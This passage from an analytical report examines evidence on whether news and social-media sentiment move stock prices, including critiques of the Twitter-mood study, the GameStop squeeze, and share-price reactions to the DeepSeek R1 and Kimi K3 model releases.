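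In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007), Tetlock looked for an effect on the whole market from a daily Wall Street Journal column, "Abreast of the Market", between 1984 and 1999. A program counted the column's words in 77 categories of a psychological dictionary, and he combined the counts into one score that mostly reflected words about negativity, weakness, failure and falling. He set each year's category weights from the previous year's columns to avoid using information from the future.

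The Dow fell by about 0.08 per cent the day after a column one standard deviation more pessimistic than usual, and most of the fall reversed within a week. The column summarised what the market had just done, and its writers usually started on it before trading closed, so it probably told professional traders nothing new. The reversal also suggests this, and Tetlock rejected the idea that the column contained new information about company values. He noted, however, that a sudden drop in investors' willingness to take risks would produce the same pattern as unjustified pessimism.

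He could not tell whether the column made investors gloomier or only reflected gloom they already felt. Later research used the fact that several journalists took turns writing it, on a rota unrelated to the day's events. Between 1970 and 2007, the writer's identity alone helped predict the Dow's short-term returns. Few results in this field come closer to showing that the wording of a report can move prices.

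### The Twitter mood study

The best-known result in this field is much weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010) reported 87.6 per cent accuracy in predicting whether the Dow would rise or fall on a given day. The paper appeared in a computing journal in 2011 and had more than 2,500 Google Scholar citations by April 2017.

Bollen, Mao and Zeng collected 9.85 million tweets from 2008 and kept those in which people described their own feelings, with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me". One program scored the tweets as positive or negative, and another scored six moods, labelled Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. The researchers then forecast the Dow from its own changes over the previous one to seven days, and tested whether adding each of the seven scores for the same days improved the forecast.

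The Calm score improved the forecast when the study used two to six days of data, and the ordinary positive or negative score made little difference. But the study tested seven scores over seven time spans, which makes 49 tests. At its 10 per cent significance threshold, about five of 49 tests on pure noise would pass by chance, and seven of the study's tests passed. Five of those seven were for Calm, but they used overlapping data, so they are closer to one finding than to five.

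The famous accuracy figure comes from a different test. Bollen and colleagues trained a neural network on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on only 15 trading days, from 1 to 19 December. With Calm included, the network predicted the direction correctly on 13 of them, or 86.7 per cent, which is the figure in the paper's results table. The abstract gives 87.6 per cent, presumably by mistake, since no number of correct days out of 15 produces that figure.

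The network got 11 of the 15 days right using past prices alone, and 13 with Twitter mood added. A method that is right 73 per cent of the time would get at least 13 of 15 right about one time in five, whereas tossing a coin would do so about once in 270 attempts. Bollen and colleagues also tried seven ways of adding mood. Two beat the version without mood, two matched it and three did worse.

Lachanski and Pav tried to reproduce the result. They bought the matching tweets from Twitter but got only about 90 per cent of the original data, because users had deleted the rest. The original scoring program was private, so they built their own measures of calm. When they started the sample in July 2007 instead of February 2008, they found no significant relationship between calm and the Dow. Bollen and colleagues had access to the earlier tweets but did not explain why they left them out.

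Within the original dates, one of the new measures appeared to be related to the Dow, but it did not help predict the next 40 trading days. A simple model got 60 per cent of those days right with or without it. When Lachanski and Pav trained the simple model on the longer sample, adding calm gave one more correct day out of 40, but in a more flexible model it gave four fewer.

They also noticed that the original study rescaled each day's mood using the average of the days before and after it. Suppose the market falls on Tuesday and people become anxious. Their anxiety lowers the average used for Monday, so Monday looks unusually calm. Monday's score then contains information about Tuesday's market that nobody had on Monday. Bollen and colleagues wrote that they did not rescale the data for the neural network, but did not say whether they rescaled it for the 49 tests.

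Without the original program, Lachanski and Pav could not prove what went wrong, and their own measure of calm may have missed something. Still, the original claim rested on two extra days in December 2008 and would need much better evidence. Derwent Capital Markets, a hedge fund that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants, closed in less than a year. Its assets sold for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million.

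### Posts that contained information

The evidence that text carries information is much stronger for text about individual companies. *More Than Words*, by Tetlock, Saar-Tsechansky and Macskassy (2008), used news stories about large American companies from 1980 to 2004. A higher share of negative words predicted lower profits in the next quarter, even after allowing for analysts' forecasts and recent returns. This predictive power came almost entirely from stories that mentioned earnings, so the negative words seem to have reflected facts about the business.

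Share prices reacted quickly but not completely. When a newswire story was one standard deviation more negative than usual, the company's abnormal return the next day was 0.032 percentage points lower. Returns from two days before publication to ten days after it differed by about 0.62 percentage points between companies whose stories had many negative words and companies whose stories had few. Only about 0.11 points of this difference came on the day after publication, so a study of next-day returns alone misses most of the market's response to news.

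Chen, De, Hu and Hwang (2014) applied a similar method to nearly 100,000 opinion articles published on the investment website Seeking Alpha between 2005 and 2012, along with readers' comments. When the proportion of negative words in articles about a company was one percentage point higher, its shares returned about 0.38 per cent less over the next three months. Negative articles and comments also predicted disappointing profits. This is good evidence that they contained information about the companies, since three months is long enough for a temporary panic to pass, and a pessimistic article cannot easily lower a company's profits.

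Gu and Kurov (2020) reached a similar conclusion about tweets on individual companies. The sentiment of these tweets predicted returns that did not later reverse. According to the summary in Wang and Wei's *Event-Aware Sentiment Factors from LLM-Augmented Financial Tweets* (2025), the tweets contained new and relevant information that prices quickly absorbed. Some of that information concerned coming changes in analysts' recommendations and company profits.

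Articles on the same website about the whole market give a different result. Lachana and Schröder measured sentiment in Seeking Alpha's section on the day's market and found that it was related to short-term market returns, but that the effect was temporary. Tetlock's two studies likewise found a reversal after a column about the whole market and lasting effects after stories about single companies.

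A plausible reason is that someone who reads a small company's accounts carefully can learn something few others know, but almost nobody has private knowledge about the whole stock market. Posts about AI fall between these cases. An engineer may know something important about how much computing a new method needs, but a writer predicting the future of the economy has about as much private knowledge as a newspaper columnist.

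### GameStop

WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum famous for jokes and reckless bets, provides evidence for both information and herding. Its users publish long research posts, known as due diligence, that recommend buying or selling a particular share. Bradley and colleagues (2024) found in *Place Your Bets?* that before 2021 these recommendations predicted later returns and news about companies' profits.

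By the end of 2020, short sellers had borrowed and sold more shares of GameStop, an American chain of video-game shops, than were available for ordinary trading. Keith Gill, a financial analyst who posted on WallStreetBets, argued that the company was worth more than its price. Other users bought the shares, and the price rose. Short sellers who needed to limit their losses then had to buy too, which pushed the price higher in what traders call a short squeeze. The shares rose from about $17 at the start of January 2021 to about $348 on 27 January, then fell to near $40 by 19 February.

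SEC staff later concluded that buyers' enthusiasm did more to keep the price up for weeks than short sellers buying back shares. Gill's analysis may well have justified a price above $17, but nothing new about the company's video game business made it worth twenty times as much in less than a month, so somebody who bought at $200 was mostly betting that other people would pay more.

Kmak, Chmurzyński and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment*, tested whether the tone of posts closely tracks such a price, using about 7 million WallStreetBets posts from January to March 2021. Word lists work poorly on the forum's language. For example, the symbol for "to the moon", meaning that the price would soar, appeared more than 1.4 million times. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT label a sample of posts and used the labels to train a smaller language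 model on the forum's slang.

Even with the improved scores, the correlation between sentiment and GameStop's price was only 0.05, compared with 0.52 for the number of comments. The pattern was the same for shares in the cinema chain AMC, which were also popular on the forum. Comments helped to predict price changes and price changes helped to predict comments, so the results do not establish which came first.

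This null result has limits. The period contained about 60 trading days, the researchers chose both companies because their shares had soared, and most of the labelled posts were positive. If nearly everyone on a forum is enthusiastic every day, enthusiasm cannot explain why the price rose on one day and fell on another, though the number of people posting could.

Bradley and colleagues found that, after the squeeze, the forum's research posts no longer predicted returns. The forum had the same rules and the same kind of post, but millions of new users had arrived within weeks, and more of the posts recommended a share because other people were likely to buy it. Evidence that a website's posts were informative before it became famous is therefore weak evidence that they will be informative afterwards.

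### Sentiment and attention

Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz (2022) studied the shares that users of the trading app Robinhood bought most heavily each day. Over the next 20 trading days, those shares had an average abnormal return of −4.7 per cent. This effect is far larger than those in most studies of text, but it applies only to extreme cases in which many small investors buy the same share at once.

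Outages of the Robinhood app provided a natural experiment. During outages, small investors' trading fell most in the shares attracting the most attention, so Robinhood's users were an important part of the trading in those shares. Outages are unrelated to the value of any particular company, so they are better evidence of cause than a correlation between posts and prices.

It is less clear whether these investors were herding. The app listed the day's biggest movers, and thousands of people may have bought the same share because they saw the same list. Cipriani and Guarino would call this spurious herding, since nobody needed to copy anyone or ignore their own information. The buyers still lost money on average, but in that case it was because they chose from the shares the app listed.

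Attention can lead to low returns because a small investor who notices a share can easily buy it, but can sell it only if they already own it or are willing to sell short. A burst of attention therefore brings in more buyers than sellers, and the price rises for a while and then falls back. The pattern of low returns was found long before Robinhood existed. In *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns*, Antweiler and Frank (2002) studied companies discussed in more than 35 million Yahoo! Finance messages between 1999 and 2001, and found that those with the most messages had unusually poor later returns.

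The period a study covers matters because a share's price can rise at first when it gets more attention. An earlier study by the economist Peter Wysocki found that a doubling of overnight messages about a share was followed by an abnormal return of about 0.18 per cent the next day. A researcher who looked only at that day might conclude that the posters had information other investors lacked.

In *Echo Chambers*, Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023) studied how about 400,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for investors, chose whom to read. Users who were optimistic about a share were five times as likely as pessimists to follow an optimist. Over 50 days, the optimists saw 62 more optimistic messages about the share than the pessimists did, and 24 fewer pessimistic ones. Investors who formed their opinions this way later earned lower returns.

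In Bikhchandani and colleagues' cascade model, people see everyone who acted before them. Here, investors choose to follow people who agree with them and may then treat that agreement as evidence. Thirty optimistic messages are very weak evidence if the reader has already stopped following the pessimists.

*The Social Signal*, by Cookson, Lu, Mullins and Niessner, explains part of the conflict between these results. It compares posts on StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha, and separates sentiment from attention. Positive sentiment about a company predicted a higher return the next day, but high attention predicted a lower one. This is how researchers who measured the tone of articles could find useful information even though others, who measured excitement, found that investors were overpaying.

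Studies can easily mix up attention and sentiment. Suppose one company has 1,000 posts in a day, of which 600 are positive, and another has 20, of which 12 are positive. Sentiment is the same for both, at 60 per cent. But a researcher who counts positive posts will score them at 600 and 12, and will mostly be measuring attention. If attention and sentiment predict opposite returns, the result will depend on which of them varies more in the sample.

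People on the three platforms mostly talked about the same companies on the same day, and more than two-thirds of the variation in attention was common to all three. They agreed much less about whether those companies were worth buying. It is therefore risky to conclude from one website that social media was gloomy about chip shares on a given day, but much safer to conclude that chip shares were widely discussed.

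Platform design explains part of the difference. When StockTwits changed its message length limit, the market-relevant information in its posts changed too. The arrival of new users during the GameStop squeeze also affected that information, which fits what happened to the research posts on Reddit.

The study does not show how much of the sentiment effect comes from information. In an earlier version, small investors' trades following positive sentiment preceded gains, but returns soon went back to normal. One day of higher returns could come from facts not yet reflected in prices, or from increased buying by people who had read the same positive posts.

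### Scores from language models

Interpreting text more accurately has sometimes produced better forecasts. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, asked ChatGPT to classify Wall Street Journal front-page headlines and alerts from 1996 to 2022 as good or bad news for the market. A month with a higher share of good news was followed by higher market returns for up to six months. Bad news did not predict returns, perhaps because investors react to it faster.

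The share of good news explained only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in the next month's return. Even so, Chen and colleagues estimate that using the forecasts from 2006 onwards would have been worth 4.9 per cent a year to a moderately cautious investor, or about 3.6 per cent after a trading cost of 0.5 per cent. The investor would have adjusted the portfolio only once a month, so costs would have taken a smaller share of the gain than in daily strategies.

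Look-ahead bias is a concern because the version of ChatGPT they used had learned from text up to September 2021. They found that it forecast about as well after that date as before, which is reassuring, though the test covered only 15 months. However, the Chinese model DeepSeek, an older language model called BERT and the usual word lists all failed to predict the market from the same newspaper. ChatGPT may understand English news better, but when only one of several methods succeeds, as Calm did among the Twitter moods, chance is also a reasonable explanation.

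Wang and Wei used a language model to label tweets by subject as well as tone. The model sorted about 85,000 tweets into more than 70 types of event, including rumours, brand boycotts and excitement among small investors. Shares with high scores for rumour had lower returns over the next one to seven days. Those with high scores for excitement among small investors also had lower returns at first, but the pattern had changed by the seventh day.

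This fits the evidence on attention, but some of the results could be due to chance. Testing more than 70 labels over four holding periods gives at least 280 comparisons, about 14 of which would look significant at the 5 per cent level by luck. Wang and Wei also added up the tone of all the tweets with a given label, so a share could get a high score just because many people were tweeting about it.

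A different problem is that the results they report for their main trading strategy are hard to reconcile. They give a yearly return of 8 per cent and a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) of 5, which together imply a yearly standard deviation of only 1.6 per cent. Yet the strategy at one point lost 15.2 per cent from its peak, more than nine times that standard deviation, so the reported profit deserves little weight.

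More recent research supports a modest version of the claim that stories carry information. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* describes studies in which researchers used language models to turn news stories into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then used those numbers to forecast returns. Share prices took up to a few days to respond fully to news, and sophisticated investors could have earned a small profit from the delay after trading costs.

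### How trading costs use up a small effect

Many other reported profits disappear after trading costs. Suppose a share costs $50 and a news story about it is one standard deviation more negative than usual. *More Than Words* estimates that the share's return the next day will be 0.032 percentage points lower, or 1.6 cents. A trader who sells the share short and buys it back a day later must pay the gap between the buying and selling prices. If the gap is one cent, the trader can expect a profit of 0.6 cents a share, but a two-cent gap turns that into an expected loss of 0.4 cents.

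The researchers also tested a stronger version, in which an investor buys shares with few negative words in their news and sells short those with many, replacing the whole portfolio every day. Before costs, this strategy would have earned 21.1 per cent a year from 1980 to 2004, or about 0.076 per cent a day over 252 trading days. But the investor would also have paid the trading cost 252 times a year. The table shows the return compounded after subtracting a daily trading cost.

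| Cost of buying and selling, per day | Return left per day | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076% | 21.1% |
| 0.02% | 0.056% | 15.2% |
| 0.05% | 0.026% | 6.8% |
| 0.10% | −0.024% | −5.9% |

A transaction cost of 0.10 per cent, which *More Than Words* treats as reasonable, turns an excellent investment into a losing one. These costs are usually higher for small companies, where researchers also tend to find the largest effects. Claims from people who sell sentiment data need particular care. Bloomberg, for example, tested trading strategies based on its own Twitter scores and stated that it assumed no transaction costs.

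Trading costs also explain why small errors in prices can last. If trading costs 0.1 per cent and a gloomy column pushes the market down by 0.08 per cent, an investor who knows the fall is unjustified may be unable to profit from correcting it. But the same cost would not deter anyone from betting against a 10 per cent error, so only the other limits to arbitrage can explain why an error that large lasts.

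## DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026

Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 per cent on Monday 27 January 2025, too much for effects of a tenth of a per cent to explain. The company lost $589 billion in market value, a record according to Insurance Journal. Commentators blamed R1, an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier.

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3, and American share indexes fell by almost exactly as much as they had after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the two episodes and found that different companies had the largest losses in each.

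### The week between release and sell-off

On 27 December 2024, DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the model from which it went on to build R1. The report put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, a figure that later alarmed investors. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained model and run it on their own computers.

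US stock markets were closed that Monday, and most of the week passed without a large reaction. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025). By then, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on X. Shares in Japanese chip-equipment makers fell first on Monday 27 January, with Advantest down 8.8 per cent, as Dataconomy (2025) reported, and the selling reached New York hours later. US Google searches for DeepSeek peaked on Tuesday, the day after the crash.

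Investors had some good reasons to take a week to react. DeepSeek was describing its own work, and outsiders needed time to run the model and check the claims. Taboga dates the market's reaction to the point when independent analyses and download figures had begun to circulate. President Trump had also just announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, which was good news for chip investors. Finally, somebody had to explain, in terms that fund managers would follow, why a cheap Chinese model could lower Nvidia's profits.

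Even so, the R1 story contained little new information. The cost figure was a month old, and the model and its price had been public for a week. Most of what emerged over the weekend was evidence that the model was popular. Download figures suggest that ordinary people found it useful, but they are an odd reason to sell chip shares, since a chatbot needs more chips as more people use it.

The delay also causes trouble for researchers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1 twice in its AI event calendar, once for the release on 20 January and once for its "market recognition" on 27 January. The later date is included because prices moved that day, so using it as evidence that prices reacted is circular.

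### What the cost figure left out

The number that spread online was "$6 million", which people often compared with the billions of dollars that American companies were spending on AI. DeepSeek's figure covered much less than that comparison implies. It excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see what it contributes, and it predated the work of turning V3 into R1. A later account put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning, one of the last stages of training, at about $294,000.

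The comparison with GPT-4 is fairer, because the $79 million is also an estimate of computing costs alone. DeepSeek still looks about fourteen times cheaper, if its own figure is right. But an investor in Nvidia needed to know how much a company must spend on chips to reach the frontier, including failed experiments, and neither figure measures that.

These doubts were public at the time. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) quoted Tristan Gerra, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, who wrote on the Monday that DeepSeek's costs were "not remotely comparable" to those of a model built from scratch, because DeepSeek had built on existing research. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC the previous week that he understood DeepSeek to have 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States did not allow companies to sell to China.

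The cost of running R1 was much easier to check than the cost of training it, because anyone could download the model, rent chips and see what it cost to produce an answer. This was the strongest part of the story, though the training figure got most of the attention.

### How the discussion spread

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, studied posts about DeepSeek on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They sorted users into 17 groups by profession or by attitude to AI. In the groups closest to AI, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, posts about DeepSeek rose slightly shortly after 20 January. Most other groups hardly mentioned it until 27 January. Interest therefore rose among specialists about a week before it did in most other groups, which fits the delay in share prices.

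Huynh and colleagues then used a model from epidemiology to separate the influence of posts by accounts people follow from the influence of things outside the network, such as news reports. To measure the outside influence, they looked only at users who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek, and compared how often these users started posting on 27 January and in a quiet period. To measure spread within a group, they estimated a reproduction number. When it is above 1, a discussion can grow through the network without further outside influence.

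Economists were 342 times as likely as usual to start posting for outside reasons, but their reproduction number was only 1.03. For AI researchers, the figures were 19 times and 1.37. Economists seem to have reacted mainly to the news and much less to one another. The multiple for AI researchers may be low because they were already talking about DeepSeek. Activists for and against AI reacted almost equally strongly to the outside news, at 112 and 110 times the usual rate. However, the supporters' reproduction number was 1.81, compared with 1.08 for the opponents, and the supporters discussed the news for longer.

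This does not show that posts caused the crash. The "outside news" of 27 January included the crash itself, which was one reason the researchers chose that date. In nearly all the groups with enough data, the number of active users peaked about a day and a half after the start of Monday. Since the study counts users as active for 24 hours after a post, the busiest 24 hours probably began around the middle of Monday. Much of the discussion was therefore about a fall in share prices that had already started.

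### Nvidia's abnormal return

The S&P 500 fell by 1.5 per cent on 27 January. If Nvidia's beta was 2, and ignoring alpha, which is tiny for a single day, the formula for abnormal returns gives:

abnormal return = −17.0 − (2 × −1.5) = −14.0 per cent

The choice of beta makes little difference to Nvidia's abnormal return, which is −14.75 per cent with a beta of 1.5 and −13.25 per cent with a beta of 2.5. Nvidia's own weight in the index matters more. If Nvidia made up about 7 per cent of the S&P 500, the other companies together fell by only about 0.3 per cent, and Nvidia's abnormal return measured against them was about −16 per cent.

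So hardly any of the fall came from a bad day for shares in general. We cannot tell from the formula whether DeepSeek was the reason, but the pattern across companies helps. Shares in Vistra and Constellation Energy, electricity companies that had gained from the building of data centres, also fell. Shares in Meta, which buys huge numbers of AI chips and would save money if it needed fewer, rose by 1.9 per cent. If investors had simply been frightened of anything to do with AI, they would have sold Meta too.

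### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on an index of model ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, close to the best American models. Gordon (2026) noted in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many people, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for another six months.

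K3 was not especially cheap, however. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times that of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). K3 also used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Taboga therefore compared the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis test, which was $2,437 for K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 for GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared.

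His figures for share prices, in per cent, run from the close on the first date to the close on the last:

| Index or share | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Zhipu AI | Not yet listed | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
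| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Tencent | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |

In Taboga's explanation, investors heard two different stories and understood both. R1 seemed to show that a company could make a frontier model with far fewer chips, which is bad news for chip sellers. K3 came with no such claim, but it added another supplier of very good models at roughly the existing price, which is bad news for companies that sell models and little else. Zhipu and MiniMax were such companies, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they can make money from AI through their large businesses in other areas.

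The contrast is sharper in abnormal returns. With the same beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −4.6 + 3.0 = −1.6 per cent in July 2026, compared with −14.0 per cent in January 2025. Model prices also fit Taboga's account. Zhipu's own model was much cheaper than K3, so its shareholders can hardly have feared that K3 would undercut it. They were probably worried that customers would prefer the better model. Goldman Sachs similarly attributed the fall to doubt about whether a Chinese laboratory could stay ahead for long, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*.

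The two episodes are not fully comparable. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so they have no share price reaction to R1 to compare with July's. The January figures cover one trading day, while the July figures cover two. Alibaba and Tencent are investors in Moonshot, as Gordon mentions, which may partly explain why their shares held up.

The extra day matters most for Zhipu. Moonshot released K3 on Thursday evening in China, according to 凤凰网's *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026), after the Hong Kong stock exchange had closed. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) gives Zhipu's fall on Friday alone as 28.49 per cent. The two-day fall of 35.1 per cent therefore implies that the shares lost about 9 per cent on Thursday, before the release. Something other than K3 caused that earlier loss, unless word of the model had leaked.

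Zhipu's shares were also unusually vulnerable to a fall. They had risen by more than 1,100 per cent by mid-July (Fortune, 2026), and investors had at times valued the company at over $127 billion, about 1,200 times the previous year's revenue. That price depended almost entirely on profits far in the future, so even a modest doubt about Zhipu's lead could justify a very large fall. It may also have attracted many buyers who were only betting on a further rise and sold as soon as the rise stopped. Both explanations predict a fall like Friday's.

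### Why Taboga refuses a causal reading

Taboga does not claim that either model caused the falls in his table. Both windows came while companies were reporting their profits, and the July window also included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares. That fall had begun well before K3's release, and Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026) described chip shares entering a second week of losses on 7 July. On the Friday after the release, the chipmaker TSMC fell by 7 per cent despite having reported a 77 per cent rise in quarterly operating profit.

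Taboga also rejects treating the whole fall as the most that a release could have caused, because any good news in the same window would have offset part of the damage and made the true effect larger than the observed fall. He chose his dates by following market commentary and did not adjust the returns for market movements.

His caution is right for the chipmakers in July 2026. Their shares were already falling, and K3 gave investors no clear reason to expect lower demand for chips. His caution seems excessive for the Chinese laboratories. A war or a general loss of enthusiasm for AI should have hurt Alibaba and Tencent too, and the shares of the two companies most similar to Moonshot are unlikely to have collapsed by coincidence on the first trading day after K3's launch.

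Shares in Chinese chipmakers moved the way Taboga's account predicts. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that they rose on Monday 20 July, SMIC by as much as 5.4 per cent, because investors expected competition between laboratories to increase spending on chips. SMIC had fallen after R1. Events at Moonshot supported the investors' expectation, because within 48 hours of the launch the company had to stop accepting new subscribers for lack of computing capacity.

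Shares in Andon Health, a Chinese medical device maker that owns up to 4 per cent of Moonshot, rose by the maximum the exchange allows on four days out of five. On 14 July Andon had also forecast that its half-year profit would at least triple, largely because of its investments, so enthusiasm for anything connected with K3 may not be the only reason for the rise.

Shares in K3's rivals kept falling on the Monday, Zhipu by another 19.56 per cent and MiniMax by another 11.83 per cent. IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported that both fell sharply again in October 2026, when Moonshot presented K3's successor. The repetition makes coincidence less likely, but it does not show whether investors were judging each new model on its merits. In Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026), Steven Leung of the brokerage UOB Kay Hian said that existing models get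 hit whenever a new one appears. Traders who expect this pattern can sell before anyone has tested the new model.

### Companies that use AI

If cheap open-weight models hurt companies that sell AI, they should help companies that use it. Zhao tested this on US companies after R1's release. He counted how often managers had mentioned generative AI in their calls with investors in 2023 and 2024, and compared companies that had mentioned it with those that had not. He left out companies that make AI models or supply the hardware.

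Between 21 and 28 January 2025, companies whose managers had talked about generative AI had abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than companies whose managers had not. Zhao estimates the gain for the 733 companies in the first group at about $200 billion, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. Makers of AI models and their hardware suppliers averaged an abnormal return of −4.6 per cent over the same days.

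The gains were larger for companies short of money, which benefit most from a free model, and for companies with secrets to protect, which can run an open-weight model without sending data to a supplier. The gains did not reverse over the following month. When Zhao repeated the test with mentions of tariffs, another major topic that January, he found no effect. Investors marked down the sellers of AI but marked up its likely users, which is good evidence against a general panic about AI.

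Zhao's measure of likely users is crude, because a single mention of generative AI put a company in the group. He concedes that he cannot rule out excitement about AI from the returns alone, so he looked at what companies did next. He found that those in the group were more likely to discuss adopting open models and to use DeepSeek in the code they published. Of 925 Chinese companies that answered his question on investor websites, 23.2 per cent had deployed DeepSeek and 31.6 per cent planned to.

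### Government bonds around model releases

R1 and K3 are famous because prices moved so much, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens when a company releases a model. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at 30 release dates for major models from four American laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. They found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around these dates. Their main sample does not include DeepSeek.

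They did find one in US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures. Long-term yields fell by an average of about 0.1 percentage points around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays no interest before it matures by about 1 per cent. The decline was concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. Government bonds have no AI label to attract enthusiasts, so this is some evidence that investors think about what AI progress means for the whole economy.

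What they think is much less clear. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so faster expected growth should raise yields. The fall in yields could mean that investors expect slower growth, or that they think an extreme outcome (such as human extinction or an end to scarcity) has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss whether AI's gains could go mostly to wealthy people, who save more and so buy more bonds.

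The result also depends on which models are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added many more open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models but rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely. But opposite effects from such similar technology are suspicious, and with so few releases, the difference may be due to other news that happened to come out around the same dates.

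### Was the DeepSeek sell-off a "massive overreaction"?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used those words at Davos in January 2026, and events since the sell-off seem to support him. Nvidia's shares regained some of their loss the next day. A year later they had risen 58 per cent from their close on 27 January and were about 31 per cent above their price before the sell-off. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Investors had feared that the largest technology companies would cut capital expenditure, but in January 2026 analysts expected four of them to spend about $475 billion that year.

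This shows that the fear did not come true, but it doesn't show that the fear was unreasonable. If each task needs a tenth of the computing it used to, demand for chips falls unless people run at least ten times as many tasks. Efficiency can increase the total use of a resource, an idea called the Jevons paradox. Analysts at Mizuho and Raymond James made a version of this argument in notes that Confino quoted the day after the crash. They were right that usage would grow. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, it rose about 110-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, though some of that came from OpenRouter's own growth. But nobody could have known in January 2025 whether usage would grow fivefold or a hundredfold.

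A better test is whether the facts available on the day could justify a 14 per cent fall. In the earlier example of a fast-growing $100 share, the price drops to $86 if investors cut their growth forecast from 6 to about 5.7 per cent. That cut seems a modest response to evidence that AI companies might need far fewer chips.

The fall looks larger when expressed as a change in probability. Suppose that Nvidia would be worth 60 per cent less if efficient models led its customers to cut their orders, and that investors on Friday put the chance of this at 10 per cent. The shares fall by 14 per cent only if that chance rises to about 32 per cent. By Bayes' rule, that rise is justified if a model like R1 was about four times as likely to appear in a world where chip orders were going to fall as in one where they were going to grow. It is hard to see why it would be, since engineers had good reason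 to look for cheaper methods in both worlds, and a boom in AI would have given more of them the money to do it. If investors had already put the chance at 20 per cent, the required ratio is just under three, which is still high.

The timing also suggests that the market mispriced the news. Nearly all the relevant facts were public by Friday's close, so at least one of Friday's and Monday's prices was wrong, unless the weekend's analyses justified a half-trillion-dollar change in value. Investors may have panicked on Monday, or they may have ignored a technical report the week before that they should have read.

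Hassabis has a stake in the question because his laboratory's parent company was spending heavily on AI. The investment bank Jefferies, however, called the reaction "largely overdone" on the Monday itself, before it could have known how 2025 would turn out. The fall was probably too large, but some fall was reasonable because R1 was cheap to run and nobody yet knew how much more AI people would use as a result.

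## The report on failed AI projects and the short sellers' posts of 2025

AI shares fell sharply on Tuesday 19 August 2025, this time without a new model to explain the fall. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, lost more than 9 per cent. Oracle lost nearly 6 per cent, the chip companies AMD and Arm about 5 per cent each, and Nvidia 3.5 per cent (Smith, 2025, *AI anxiety has sent markets into a tizzy*). Much of the press linked the fall to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study that had supposedly found that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilot projects were failing.

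### Where the 95 per cent came from

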